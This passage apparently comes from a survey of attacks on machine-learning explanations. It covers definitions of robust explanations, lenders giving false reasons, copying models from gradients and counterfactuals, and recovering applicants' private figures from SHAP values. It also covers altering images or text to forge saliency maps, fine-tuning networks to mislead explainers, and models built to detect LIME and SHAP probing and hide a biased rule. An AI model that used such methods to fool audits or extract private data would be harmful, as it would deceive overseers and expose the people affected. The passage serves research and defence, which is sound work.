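Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked the smoothed explainers directly, as an attacker who knew of the defence would, and found that they still resisted far better than the plain ones. Anders and colleagues got a similar result when they tested their projected maps this way. Both tests are at least partial exceptions to Baniecki and Biecek's finding that nobody had studied such an attacker, though they only apply the original attack to the defended explainer.

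The search used in the experiment needs the classifier's internals, which a deployed service does not give attackers if it returns only predictions and maps.

### Definitions of a robust explanation

The bound on curvature is one of several guarantees that authors call robustness. Noppel and Wressnegger organize these guarantees by two choices. The first is which pairs of inputs the guarantee covers: all pairs, pairs at most δ apart, pairs with the same predicted class, or pairs that are both close and in the same class. The second is how much the two explanations may differ: not at all, by at most a fixed amount ε, or by at most K times the distance between the inputs, which is a *Lipschitz* condition with Lipschitz constant K. Noppel and Wressnegger ignore scale when comparing explanations, so doubling every number in one makes no difference.

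Combining the four kinds of pair with the three limits gives twelve definitions. They form a hierarchy because the stricter ones imply the weaker ones. Noppel and Wressnegger dismiss three as too strict to be useful. For example, requiring identical explanations for all inputs in a class would force a lender to give every refused applicant the same reason.

One lemma links the Lipschitz condition to the fixed limit. If explanations change by at most K times the distance, and the inputs are at most δ apart, then the explanations differ by at most K × δ. With K = 2 and δ = 0.1, no change to the input of up to 0.1 can move the explanation by more than 0.2. (The lemma as printed has the inequality between ε and Kδ the wrong way round, but its proof has it right.)

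The converse is false. Suppose an explanation jumps by 0.15 whenever debt crosses 1.9. The jump is within the limit of 0.2, but two applicants on either side of 1.9 can be arbitrarily close, so no value of K works. Therefore, if a model switches rules at 1.9, no explainer can both report the switch accurately and satisfy a Lipschitz condition.

A second lemma extends a local guarantee to the whole space. If the Lipschitz condition holds within distance δ of every input, it holds at any distance, because the path between any two inputs can be divided into short steps and the changes added up. For example, if K = 2 and two inputs are 1 apart, ten steps of 0.1 each change the explanation by at most 0.2, so the two explanations differ by at most 2. The argument requires every intermediate point to be a valid input, which rules out categories such as marital status. Checking the condition around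 only one input is also not enough.

Most guarantees are of that narrower kind. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, so an operator can calculate the largest ball around an input that stays inside its region, and the gradient is constant within that ball. Noppel and Wressnegger describe a method by Levine and colleagues that runs the model on many noisy copies of an input. The method guarantees, with a stated probability, that a certain share of the top-ranked features stays the same within a fixed radius of the input.

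Noppel and Wressnegger warn that results about the gradient do not carry over directly to the explainers in use, which process the gradient further. Taking absolute values or keeping the largest value among the colour channels cannot increase the difference between two maps, but rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 can.

The choice of input pairs also determines which attacks a guarantee covers. A guarantee that covers only pairs of inputs with the same predicted class limits prediction-preserving attacks but not dual attacks.

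### What one customer can check

None of these definitions protects anyone from a service that lies, since a false explanation can be perfectly robust.

A customer can't tell from her own case alone whether a lender has lied about the reason for its decision. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but tells her that it refuses everyone with a debt above 1.5. Her debt is 2. An honest lender that used the debt rule would have sent her the same decision and the same explanation, so she can't tell the two lenders apart. A lender can do this for any decision and any feature it prefers to cite, because some rule based on that feature will always produce the decision that one person received.

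Customers can expose the lie by comparing cases. If the lender claims to use only income, years employed and debt, and two applicants with identical figures receive different decisions on the same day, the claim is false. But the two applicants have to find each other, and their figures have to match exactly. If no two applicants have the same figures, some rule based on those figures, possibly a very complicated one, will fit every decision the lender has made. Even all the customers together could not then refute the lender if it claimed only that postcodes play no part.

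Applicants have a better chance of refuting a false explanation if the lender commits to something more specific. If the lender claims to use a linear formula, three applicants who differ only in debt can refute the claim when the one with the middle amount is refused and the other two are accepted. A counterfactual also commits the lender. The applicant who paid her debt down to 0.5, as the lender had advised, and was still refused has evidence that the explanation was wrong, unless the lender can plausibly say it has since updated its model.

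The result assumes only that the customer sees just her own case and that the service can give any explanation. Ordinary customers of remote services are usually in that position. Regulators may be able to send many queries and demand internal records, but Noppel and Wressnegger list as an open question how far public authorities could verify a system's workings this way.

### What a feature's number leaves open

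Even an honest and exact attribution may not answer the question that its reader has in mind. The refused applicant's SHAP value for debt is −0.8, and she may conclude that reducing her debt a little would help. In the lender's linear model it would. But suppose that another lender replaces the term −0.4 × debt with

−0.88 × debt + 0.32 × (debt² − 1)

and keeps the rest of the formula. At a debt of 2 the new term is −1.76 + 0.96 = −0.8, as before. Its average over all applicants is zero, also as before, because standardised debt has mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, all three SHAP values are therefore the same as for the first lender, and so is her score. But when she reduces her debt from 2 to 1.5, this term falls from −0.8 to −0.92, and her score gets worse.

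The example needs no attacker and only one curved term. It works because a SHAP value depends on the prediction for this applicant and on averages over other applicants, and a modeller can change how the score behaves close to her without changing any of those quantities. Any explainer that relies only on such quantities has the same limitation, so a reader cannot tell from its numbers alone how the score would respond to a small change in a feature.

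The gradient would reveal the problem at a debt of 2, where the new term has a slope of +0.4. But the gradient is unreliable for large changes. If she reduced her debt to the average, 0, the term would rise to −0.32, even though the slope at 2 suggests that less debt is worse. Running the model on a changed application is the dependable way to find out what it would get.

### Copying a model from its gradients

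The remaining theorems concern what an outsider can do with a true explanation. One gradient from the small lender reveals its model's weights. An attacker who also sees one applicant's figures and score can work out that the formula has no constant term, and so recover the whole model.

How much the explanation adds depends on what the service returns without it. If the lender publishes exact scores, anyone can find the three weights and the constant by collecting four suitable applications and solving four equations. The gradient reduces the number of queries from four to one, and with hundreds of features it removes the need for hundreds of queries.

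Returning a probability instead of a score hides the weights only slightly. If the lender converted its score of −0.6 with the usual logistic curve, the probability would be 0.354 and its gradient would be about (0.114, 0.069, −0.092). Dividing that gradient by 0.354 × (1 − 0.354) recovers the weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives this rule for logistic models, which requires one gradient and one prediction.

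Their main theorem extends the attack to a neural network with one layer of h hidden ReLUs, which computes

f(x) = w₁ max(A₁·x, 0) + … + wₕ max(Aₕ·x, 0)

Each hidden unit switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space. These boundaries divide the space into cells, and the gradient is constant within each cell. The attacker queries gradients at points along a random line. When two points have different gradients, at least one unit must switch between them, and the attacker keeps halving the interval until it probably contains only one switch. The difference between the two gradients is then that unit's weights, apart from the sign. After finding all h units, the attacker determines the signs by solving linear equations from 2h further predictions.

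The two-unit network f(x) = 2 max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0) illustrates the central step. Its gradient is (0, 1) at (−1, 1) and (2, 1) at (1, 1). The difference, (2, 0), is the first unit's input weight vector, (1, 0), multiplied by its output weight, 2.

The attack succeeds with high probability after on the order of h log h queries, where h is the number of hidden units, regardless of the number of input features. This is close to the minimum. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights, and each query returns 785 numbers (the gradient and the prediction), so no method could recover an arbitrary network of this size with fewer than 100 such queries. Hiding the gradient does not prevent the attack. Milli and colleagues show that an attacker can estimate each gradient by changing the inputs slightly, one at a time, which multiplies the number of queries by roughly the number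 of features.

The theorem requires that the hidden units' weight vectors be linearly independent, so a network can't have more hidden units than input features, which limits the small lender's network to three. The attacker must also be able to submit any real numbers and receive exact gradients. Few deployed networks are so small and shallow, and Milli and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to networks with one more layer. They also call the service that would return such explanations "hypothetical".

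Their experiments dropped most of these restrictions, so the guarantee no longer applied. They trained one copy to match both the predictions and the gradients of the original, and another to match the predictions alone. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the copy reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. On CIFAR10, the same kind of network needed 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only tenfold. Gradients smoothed with SmoothGrad helped the attacker about as much as raw ones.

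An attacker who receives gradients needs fewer queries partly because each gradient contains more information than a set of class probabilities. Ten gradients for MNIST images contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 sets of ten class probabilities contain 10,000. Limiting the number of queries would therefore do little to stop this attacker, but limiting the detail of each answer might do more.

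An attacker who has no suitable images can send random noise. For the MNIST convolutional network, 10 gradient queries on noise produced a copy with 84 per cent accuracy, while 10,000 queries without gradients produced one with 71 per cent. In some cases, the attacker's choice of network mattered more than gradients. Gradients helped very little when Milli and colleagues tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18.

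### Recovering an applicant from her SHAP values

Someone who knows the lender's secret weights and obtains the applicant's SHAP report, (0.5, −0.3, −0.8), can recover her private figures by dividing each value by its weight. Her income is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, her years employed are −0.3 / 0.3 = −1, and her debt is −0.8 / −0.4 = 2.

The intruder can learn the weights without a gradient if he is another customer of the same lender. He knows his own figures, and if none of them is zero, he can divide each of his SHAP values by the matching figure to get the weights. He can then work out anyone else's figures from their report.

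SHAP values are measured from the mean, so the intruder also has to know the means, which are zero here. Correlation between features makes the calculation harder but not impossible. If income and years employed were correlated, the report would be (0.7, −0.5, −0.8), and simple division would give the wrong income, 1.4. But the two affected values are still linear in her income and years employed, so an intruder who knows the correlation can solve for both.

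Rounding makes the result less precise. If the lender reports one decimal place, −0.8 could be anything from −0.85 to −0.75, which puts her debt between 1.875 and 2.125. The closer a feature's weight is to zero, the wider this range, and a feature with zero weight cannot be recovered.

Toma and Kikuchi, whose work Oksuz and colleagues summarise, proved that an input to a linear regression model can be recovered exactly from its exact Shapley values. For other models, they searched for an input whose Shapley values match the reported ones, and tested this on three public datasets about income, bank marketing and credit cards. How well the search worked depended on the model and the search method. Recovery does not require the applicant's record to have been in the training data, so preventing the model from memorising that data would not protect her.

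Oksuz and colleagues point out that commercial systems generally return approximate Shapley values, which the theorem does not cover. This is less reassuring for linear models, because when the features are independent, each exact value takes only one subtraction and one multiplication, so approximation is unnecessary. A linear credit score explained by this formula and reported without much rounding would meet both conditions.

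### Counterfactuals as points on the boundary

In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) worked out how many counterfactuals an attacker needs to recover a linear classifier exactly. The number depends mainly on how the service measures distance.

With ordinary straight-line distance, one counterfactual is enough for an attacker to predict every decision the lender will make. The nearest counterfactual for the refused applicant, (1, −1, 2), is (1.6, −0.64, 1.52). The difference between them, (0.6, 0.36, −0.48), is 1.2 times the lender's weights. The two are proportional because the shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, as are the weights. The attacker can use the difference as the weights and calculate the matching cut-off from the counterfactual, which lies on the boundary. Multiplying the weights and cut-off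 by the same positive number changes no decision.

If the service instead measures distance by adding up the changes in each feature, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, the nearest counterfactual raises income to 2.2 and leaves the other features unchanged. This reveals one point on the boundary and shows that no other feature has a larger weight, but many boundaries would produce the same counterfactual. Otto and colleagues prove that p + 1 counterfactuals are enough to determine the boundary in such cases, where p is the number of features, so four are enough for the small lender.

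They give similar limits for *robust* counterfactuals, which lie a little beyond the boundary so that small later changes in the applicant's figures do not reverse the decision:

| Service returns | Smooth distance, such as straight-line | Distance with corners, such as the sum of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 1 counterfactual | p + 1 counterfactuals |
| Robust counterfactual | 1 counterfactual and 1 ordinary decision | p + 1 counterfactuals and p + 1 ordinary decisions |

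Otto and colleagues conclude that the choice of distance significantly affects security. Counterfactuals that change few features suit people best and also reveal less per answer. But this protection is weak, because with 20 features an attacker would need at most 21 counterfactuals, and a query limit strict enough to prevent that would also inconvenience honest applicants.

An attacker can also learn from counterfactuals they did not choose. If the nearest counterfactual is at distance ρ from an applicant, everyone closer to her than ρ must get the same decision as she does. For the refused applicant and straight-line distance, ρ is about 0.85. Even decisions given without explanations can imply other decisions. If a lender with a linear rule on debt alone accepts someone with a debt of 1 and refuses someone with a debt of 2, it must refuse everyone with a debt above 2. Otto and colleagues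 give a formula that finds all such implied decisions for any number of features.

Their results apply to linear classifiers, including logistic regression, and they note that regulated fields such as banking often restrict the use of non-linear models. The theorem therefore fits real lenders better than most in this area, but its other assumptions are less realistic. It requires every combination of real numbers to be a valid input, whereas application forms contain categories and whole numbers. It also requires the service to return the exact nearest counterfactual. A lender that rounds its answers, or recommends only changes that applicants can realistically make, returns an approximation or a different point. An attacker could probably still build a close copy of the model from such answers, but the theorem does not prove that.

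Decision trees, like linear models, can be recovered exactly. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna et al., 2025) presents an attack that reconstructs trees, and ensembles of trees, so that the copy gives the same answer as the original on every possible input. A tree consists of questions such as "is debt above 1.5?", and the nearest counterfactual lies at the threshold in one of these questions. For an applicant with a debt of 2, it might lower the debt to 1.5, which reveals the threshold. An attacker who saw only decisions would have to search for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, and would need about 12 queries to find it to within 0.001 in a range of 4.

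Because trees differ greatly in size, Khouna and colleagues bound the *competitive ratio*, which is the number of queries their attack needs divided by the number the best possible strategy would need. They also report higher fidelity with fewer queries than earlier attacks. Oksuz and colleagues note that Khouna's team checked agreement on inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space as well as on ordinary test data. The evenly drawn inputs matter because a copy can match a tree on all the usual applicants and still lack a branch that few of them reach.

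The guarantee requires optimal counterfactuals, so it does not cover a generator that returns changes only close to the smallest possible. It also requires a service that answers as many chosen queries as the attack needs. Khouna and colleagues are still concerned because regulations increasingly require explanations, and counterfactuals are a natural way to comply. A company that improved its generator until it always found the smallest change would give applicants better advice, but it would also meet the main condition of the proof.

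## Experiments that alter the input

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) described how an attacker can forge an explanation by changing only the input. Two years later, Dombrowski and colleagues used an attack of this kind to give a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat. Many later attacks follow the 2017 paper's design.

### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

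Their attacker looks for a change δ to a picture x that solves

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and x + δ has the same predicted class as x

Here I is the explanation and D measures how much two explanations differ. Ghorbani and colleagues divide the scores in each map by their total, so the attacker gains nothing by making the whole map brighter or fainter. The size limit lets every pixel change by up to ε. In their examples ε is 8, about 3 per cent of the usual range of 0 to 255, and the altered pictures look the same as the originals. The last condition fixes only the class, so the classifier's confidence could have dropped, but it hardly changed in the experiments.

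The search takes 300 steps. Each step changes every pixel value slightly, in whichever direction increases D, and trims any change larger than ε. The search then returns the picture with the largest D among those that kept their class. Gradients are constant inside each region of a ReLU network, so they don't show which direction increases D. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with softplus during the search and tested the resulting pictures on the original network.

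They tried three versions of D. The "top-k" version lowers the importance of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map. The "mass-center" version moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, because people often look there. The targeted version raises the importance of a region of the picture that the attacker picks.

The main test used 512 correctly classified pictures from ImageNet and three explainers: the gradient, Integrated Gradients, and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference picture. Ghorbani and colleagues measured how much the explanation maps changed using rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They also counted how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. By both measures, the top-k and mass-center attacks changed the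 maps far more than random noise did. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack.

The noise results show that the count of shared pixels exaggerates the damage. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 8 left an overlap of less than 30 per cent, although the overall shape of the map stayed much the same. Many of the picture's roughly 50,000 pixels have nearly equal scores, so their ranking changes easily. The shift in the map's centre of mass matched visible changes better.

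In one targeted attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, the classifier still recognised a trailer truck, but the saliency map highlighted a cloud above it. They give only examples and no average, since each picture needs its own target region. Dombrowski and colleagues' test on 100 randomly chosen pictures is better evidence that an attacker can choose what the map shows.

Explanations that cite training examples were also fragile. Influence functions estimate which training pictures would most affect a prediction if they were given more or less weight in training. Ghorbani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell roses from sunflowers, then altered 200 test pictures. With ε at 8, on average only two of the five most influential training pictures stayed in the top five. For one picture of a sunflower, the training pictures cited changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses,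 while the classifier became more confident that the picture showed a sunflower.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility partly to the number of features, because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a model has D equal weights whose squares sum to 1, and the attacker moves every feature by ε in the most harmful direction. The weighted sum then changes by ε × √D. This factor √D is 1.7 for the small lender's three features and 224 for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. Their example, a model that applies a single curve to a weighted sum, is a poor one because its gradients are always proportional to the weights, so the explanation doesn't change after they divide by the total. The argument applies to more complicated networks, in which the change that most disturbs the explanation can differ from the one that most disturbs the prediction. They also found CIFAR-10 pictures harder to attack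 than the much larger ImageNet ones. This fits the argument, but they used a different network for each dataset.

### Changing the prediction but not the explanation

It isn't obvious who would gain from these attacks. Someone who can alter a medical scan could misdirect a biopsy, but would probably do more harm by changing the diagnosis.

A more plausible beneficiary is an attacker who wants a false prediction and expects an analyst to check the explanation. Ordinary adversarial examples tend to disturb the saliency map, and researchers have proposed using this to detect them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, tested whether an attacker could get around such a check. Their search minimises

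prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

under the same size limit of about 3 per cent per pixel value. The prediction loss falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the attacker's chosen class. The explanation loss is the distance between the current map and the one the attacker wants, usually the original picture's map. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The attack targeted four explainers that work in different ways. The first is the gradient. CAM, a forerunner of GradCAM, reads the map from a late layer of the network. MASK searches for a small part of the picture that destroys the prediction when it is replaced with noise. RTS is a second neural network trained to draw maps directly. The results below are for 1,000 ImageNet pictures and the classifier ResNet-50. Distance is the average difference per pixel from the original map, on a scale of 0 to 1.

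| Explainer | Pictures given the attacker's class | Distance after an ordinary attack | Distance after the combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

So the attacker could make the map look normal and still cause almost as many false predictions. A second classifier, DenseNet-169, gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues also compared the highlighted regions of two maps by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. They counted a map as plausible if this ratio was above 0.5, and the average ratio was above 0.5 for every explainer. This standard is lenient, since two regions of equal size can reach 0.5 when a third of each lies outside the other.

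They repeated the attack on a competition-winning skin-lesion classifier, with ratios above 0.62. They judged the maps by these measures and by eye, so the experiment does not show whether a dermatologist would have noticed anything.

The attacker could also choose an entirely different map. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a randomly placed circle or rectangle, CAM's map was only 0.04 from the requested shape and 0.50 from the original map. They had much less control over the gradient map, where the distances were 0.10 and 0.16.

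This answers the objection about beneficiaries, at least for an attacker with full access to the classifier and explainer. Noppel has since proposed a composite attack, in which the attacker poisons the training data to forge the prediction and separately alters each input to forge the explanation.

### Swapping words

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, attacked explanations of text classifiers by replacing words in the input. Their program deletes each word in turn to find which matter most to the prediction. Starting with the most important, it tries up to 50 similar words as replacements. It rejects any replacement that changes the predicted label or the part of speech, or that changes the sentence's estimated meaning too much. From the rest, it keeps the one that changes the explanation most. In one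 example, "a sometimes tedious film" gradually became "a occasionally exasperating flick".

The table gives the average rank correlation between the original and new Integrated Gradients explanations for film-review sentences. In the random comparison, the program picked among the permitted swaps without regard to the explanation.

| Classifier | Chosen swaps, up to 10% of words | Random swaps, up to 10% | Chosen swaps, 40–50% of words | Random swaps, 40–50% |
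|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| BERT with adversarial training | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Explanations from LIME changed by similar amounts. Random swaps alone produced much of the fall, so much of it comes from changing any words. The attack also reordered the important words more than it replaced them. With up to 10 per cent of words changed, the more important half of the words for DistilBERT overlapped with the original half by 77 per cent after chosen swaps and 81 per cent after random ones. The gap was sometimes larger on news articles, with overlaps of 70 and 85 per cent for RoBERTa.

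A word swap is also harder to hide than a faint change to a photograph. Sinha and colleagues checked fluency by perplexity, which is higher for texts to which a language model assigns a lower probability. Perplexity rose from about 131 for the original film-review sentences to 286 for the attacked ones. An accurate explanation might also reasonably change after a swap, because "exasperating" doesn't quite mean "tedious". In the film example, the classifier's confidence in the negative label also fell from 0.98 to 0.57, though the label stayed the same.

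### Attacks without access to the model

Sinha and colleagues' search uses only a model's predictions and their explanations, so an attacker could run it against a service that returns both. Baniecki and Biecek list two similar attacks on image classifiers, by Tamam and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. Both use genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary the most successful alterations found so far.

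*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) replaces the repeated search with a single alteration. If a classifier labels a picture "dog" and its second choice is "cat", the attacker takes the picture that the classifier most confidently labels "cat" and requests the explanation for that label. The attacker then faintly blends the cat picture's most important pixel values into the same positions in the dog picture. The blending takes one step, but the attacker first needs the classifier's predictions for a collection of cat pictures to find the one it labels most confidently.

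Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet and compared it with random noise. They measured the change in an explanation by adding up the changes in its values and dividing by its original total. For the image transformer ViT-B16 and the explainer DeepLIFT SHAP, blending in a tenth of the important values at 3 per cent strength changed the explanation by 72 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for noise. The classifier's confidence changed by about one percentage point.

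For ResNet-18, the same attack changed the explanation by 38 per cent, and noise changed it by 35 per cent. When the attack used only the top 1 or 5 per cent of values, noise changed the explanation more at every strength tested. The noisy pictures also stayed closer to the originals. An attacker facing ResNet-18 and this explainer would gain little from the method, and in either case they could not choose what the new explanation highlighted.

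Tamam, Huang and Sinha and their colleagues had already attacked explanations without using a model's internals, although Pesce and colleagues say their attack differs from earlier ones because it needs no model access. Their use of a single alteration is newer, and the results on ViT-B16 are the better evidence that it works.

### Whether the model is at fault

Some researchers, including Ghorbani and colleagues in their work on saliency maps, argue that these experiments expose weak models and that the explainers are working correctly. The gradient correctly describes the network at both the original picture and the altered one, and the two maps differ because the network behaves differently at those points. The same is true of a lender that switches from scoring debt to scoring income when debt falls below 1.9. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) concludes that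 new explainers alone are not enough and that models must improve.

The argument is right about the gradient, but the explainer also matters. Ghorbani and colleagues found Integrated Gradients harder to attack than the plain gradient on the same network. Dombrowski and colleagues restored a forged map by smoothing only the copy of the network that the explainer used. RTS is an even clearer case because, once trained, it draws its maps without using the classifier. If it gives a misclassified picture a normal map, the classifier's sensitivity to small changes can't fully explain that result.

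Zhang and colleagues think that each explainer captures only one aspect of the network, which leaves an attacker room to fool both the explainer and the classifier. They prove a partial limit on such attacks for Integrated Gradients. If the explainer uses the original picture as its reference, its scores for the altered picture add up to the change in the prediction, so their absolute values must total at least that much. But if the probability rises from 0 to 1 in a picture of 50,000 pixels, the scores need to average only 0.00002 per pixel, which few people would notice. The proof also does not directly apply in practice, where the explainer uses a fixed reference such as a black picture.

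There is little evidence that better models would solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues tested a version of BERT they had trained on attacked sentences to make its predictions more robust. Its explanations were the least stable of the three models', even under random swaps, so training for robust predictions doesn't guarantee stable explanations. The result can't show whether the training helped or hurt, because they didn't test the same BERT without it.

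### Defences and their costs

Zhang and colleagues measured a defence that does not use explanations. It simplifies each picture, for example by smoothing neighbouring pixels, and raises an alarm if the prediction changes. Smoothing caught about 99 per cent of the attacks aimed at MASK and RTS. When they redesigned the attack to survive smoothing, the detection rate fell to 16.5 per cent for MASK and 3.4 per cent for RTS, and the forged maps remained about as convincing. The check needs only one more run of the classifier per filter, but an operator would also have to know how often unaltered pictures set off the alarm.

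Rieger and Hansen average the maps from several explainers. Baniecki and Biecek report that the average stays close to the original when the attacker targets only one explainer. With four equally weighted maps, forging one leaves three quarters of the average unchanged. But the operator has to run all four explainers, and the protection depends on the attacker not forging several maps at once.

Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on one explainer mostly did not carry over to others. But pictures designed to fool CAM also produced more normal maps under MASK and RTS than ordinary attacks did, with a distance of 0.18 instead of 0.28 for MASK and 0.13 instead of 0.22 for RTS. They warn that an attacker could optimise against every explainer at once, and leave that test for later work. An operator looking for attacks might do better to compare the maps than to average them, since an average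 hides disagreement. This is difficult because explainers also disagree about unaltered pictures.

Chen and colleagues change the model's training instead. Their method, attribution regularisation, penalises the network when small changes to an input alter its Integrated Gradients explanation. This slows training, and an operator who already has a model must retrain it. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Boopathy and colleagues later protected explanations better with less computation, and also made predictions harder to attack. Wang and colleagues found that stronger protection required more computation.

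Zhang and colleagues trained RTS for the opposite purpose, so that its map would change when an attack changed the prediction. The retrained explainer produced almost the same maps as before for unaltered pictures and clearly different ones for attacked pictures. An operator choosing between the two kinds of training faces the trade-off that Noppel and Wressnegger described, because stable explanations also help an attacker hide a false prediction.

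Noppel's explanation-aware adversarial training extends a standard defence for predictions, in which the trainer attacks the model during training and uses the attacked examples to correct it. His 2026 thesis compares the method with earlier ways of stabilising explanations. The trainer has to run an attack for every batch of examples, so if the attack takes ten steps, training needs roughly ten times as much computation, or more.

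A certificate proves that no change within a stated limit can forge the explanation, including changes no attacker has tried. For the lender with the curved debt term, the slope of the score with respect to debt is −0.88 + 0.64 × debt, which is 0.4 for an applicant with a debt of 2. If her recorded debt can change by at most 0.1, the slope must stay between about 0.34 and 0.46, so no such change can reverse the sign given in the explanation. If the debt can change by 0.7, the slope can fall to −0.05, so the sign is no longer guaranteed.

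For neural networks, the calculation has to bound the effects of many units at once. Baniecki and Biecek list two studies that provide such guarantees. Wicker and colleagues worked with tabular data, handwritten digits and small medical images, while Liu and colleagues certified gradient maps for a larger network that classifies photographs. A certificate doesn't show that the explanation is true, and it covers only the changes named in it, so one for faint changes to every pixel doesn't cover a sticker added to the image.

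### What photographs leave untested

Ghorbani et al. and Zhang et al. ran their main tests on pictures that the classifier originally got right. People often ask for an explanation because a decision looks wrong, and maps for wrong decisions may be easier or harder to forge.

The experiments also compare the new map with the old one, because ImageNet contains no record of which pixels a network relied on. A large difference shows that the explanation is unstable, but not which map is less faithful.

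The attackers edited pixel values directly and submitted the altered images. Someone who has to print a picture and hold it up to a camera has less control over the pixels the system receives. The smoothing test suggests that printing and photographing an image could undo some attacks, but also that an attacker who expects this can compensate.

The size limit is harder to apply to other kinds of data. A 3 per cent change in every pixel is invisible, but a bank can detect even a small change in an applicant's stated debt by checking its own records. The applicant may also be unable to change her employment history at all. By the √D argument, an attacker has far less room in a table than in a photograph, since the factor is only 20 even for a hospital record with 400 columns.

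## Experiments that alter the model, the data or the explainer

A loan applicant can change only a few of the figures on her form, but her bank can change the model, the explainer and the records that the explainer compares her with. A company that supplies models to banks can also tamper with the models before delivery. These attackers don't have to alter anyone's input, and a single change can falsify every explanation the system gives.

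### Retraining a network to mislead

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three published image classifiers and trained each a little further, a step known as fine-tuning. The training minimised

classification loss + λ × explanation loss

over the ImageNet training pictures. The classification loss kept the predictions accurate, and the explanation loss measured how far the saliency maps were from the ones the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues had used a similar sum to alter one picture at a time. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights instead, so the false maps also appeared for pictures the attacker had never seen.

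Some of the attacks only made the maps uninformative, by moving the highlighting to the picture's frame, lowering the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, or shifting the map's centre of mass. The table gives the share of 10,000 validation pictures on which each attack on GradCAM succeeded, with the altered network's accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Original accuracy | Highlighting moved to the frame | Top pixels suppressed | Centre shifted |
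|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 89% (71.5%) | 96% (72.1%) | 81% (70.6%) |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 97% (74.2%) | 99.9% (74.7%) | 67% (74.7%) |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 82% (73.7%) | 98% (73.1%) | 73% (72.4%) |

The same attacks on layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded on 27 to 99.9 per cent of pictures, by thresholds that Heo and colleagues set themselves. For example, they counted a shift of the centre as a success if it was at least a tenth of the picture's diagonal. Noppel considers such thresholds subjective and reports distances between maps instead.

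Heo and colleagues also tried to swap the explanations for "elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both. The swap worked about 95 per cent of the time on VGG19 with relevance propagation, and 76 to 88 per cent on ResNet50 with GradCAM. It almost never worked on DenseNet121. A supplier can therefore usually make a map useless, but can't always choose what it shows.

Across all the attacks, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. Heo and colleagues don't report how often the original and altered networks gave the same prediction, which is the stricter of the two checks that Noppel and Wressnegger define. The largest drop was in ResNet50, from 76.1 to 73.0 per cent. Two networks with those accuracies could disagree on 3 to 51 per cent of pictures, though the true figure is probably nearer the low end because fine-tuning started from the original weights.

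Fine-tuning might also have changed which pixels the network relied on, in which case the new maps could be accurate. Heo and colleagues tested this for one attack on one network, DenseNet121, by disturbing pixels in order of importance and recording how far the prediction score fell. When the order came from the original maps, the score fell almost identically for the original and altered versions of the network. When it came from the forged maps, both versions' scores fell less than they did with a random order. So the altered network still relied on much the same pixels as before, and the forged maps highlighted others.

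SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues could only get convincing false maps from VGG19 by losing about 10 points of top-5 accuracy (the share of pictures whose true class is among the network's top five predictions). A customer who tested the network before accepting it would notice a loss of that size.

Other researchers have altered models that work on tabular data. Dimanov and colleagues, whose work Noppel summarises, retrained models so that sensitive features received low importance scores while the predictions stayed nearly the same. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack and colleagues, 2021) describes networks trained so that their counterfactuals looked equally demanding for two groups, but a small planted change in an application led the search to a much easier counterfactual. A lender could tell only favoured customers about the change. The defences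 that Baniecki and Biecek list include one by Pawelczyk and colleagues, who look for counterfactuals that still get the desired decision when the input changes slightly.

### Models that recognise the explainer

LIME and SHAP run a model on altered inputs, many of which could never occur. Suppose the small lender's form has fields for a town and a postcode. An explainer that changes the postcode but not the town produces an address that doesn't exist. A dishonest lender could penalise certain postcodes when the address is real and use its honest formula when the address is impossible. Applicants would then get biased decisions, while the explainer would mostly measure the honest formula.

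Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models of this kind from three parts:

- a biased rule that looks only at race or gender;
- an innocent rule that uses an unrelated feature;
- a detector that sends real records to the biased rule and altered ones to the innocent rule.

The detector was a random forest of 100 decision trees. To train it against LIME, Slack and colleagues produced altered records by adding random noise to every feature. For SHAP, they replaced randomly chosen features with values from ten typical records.

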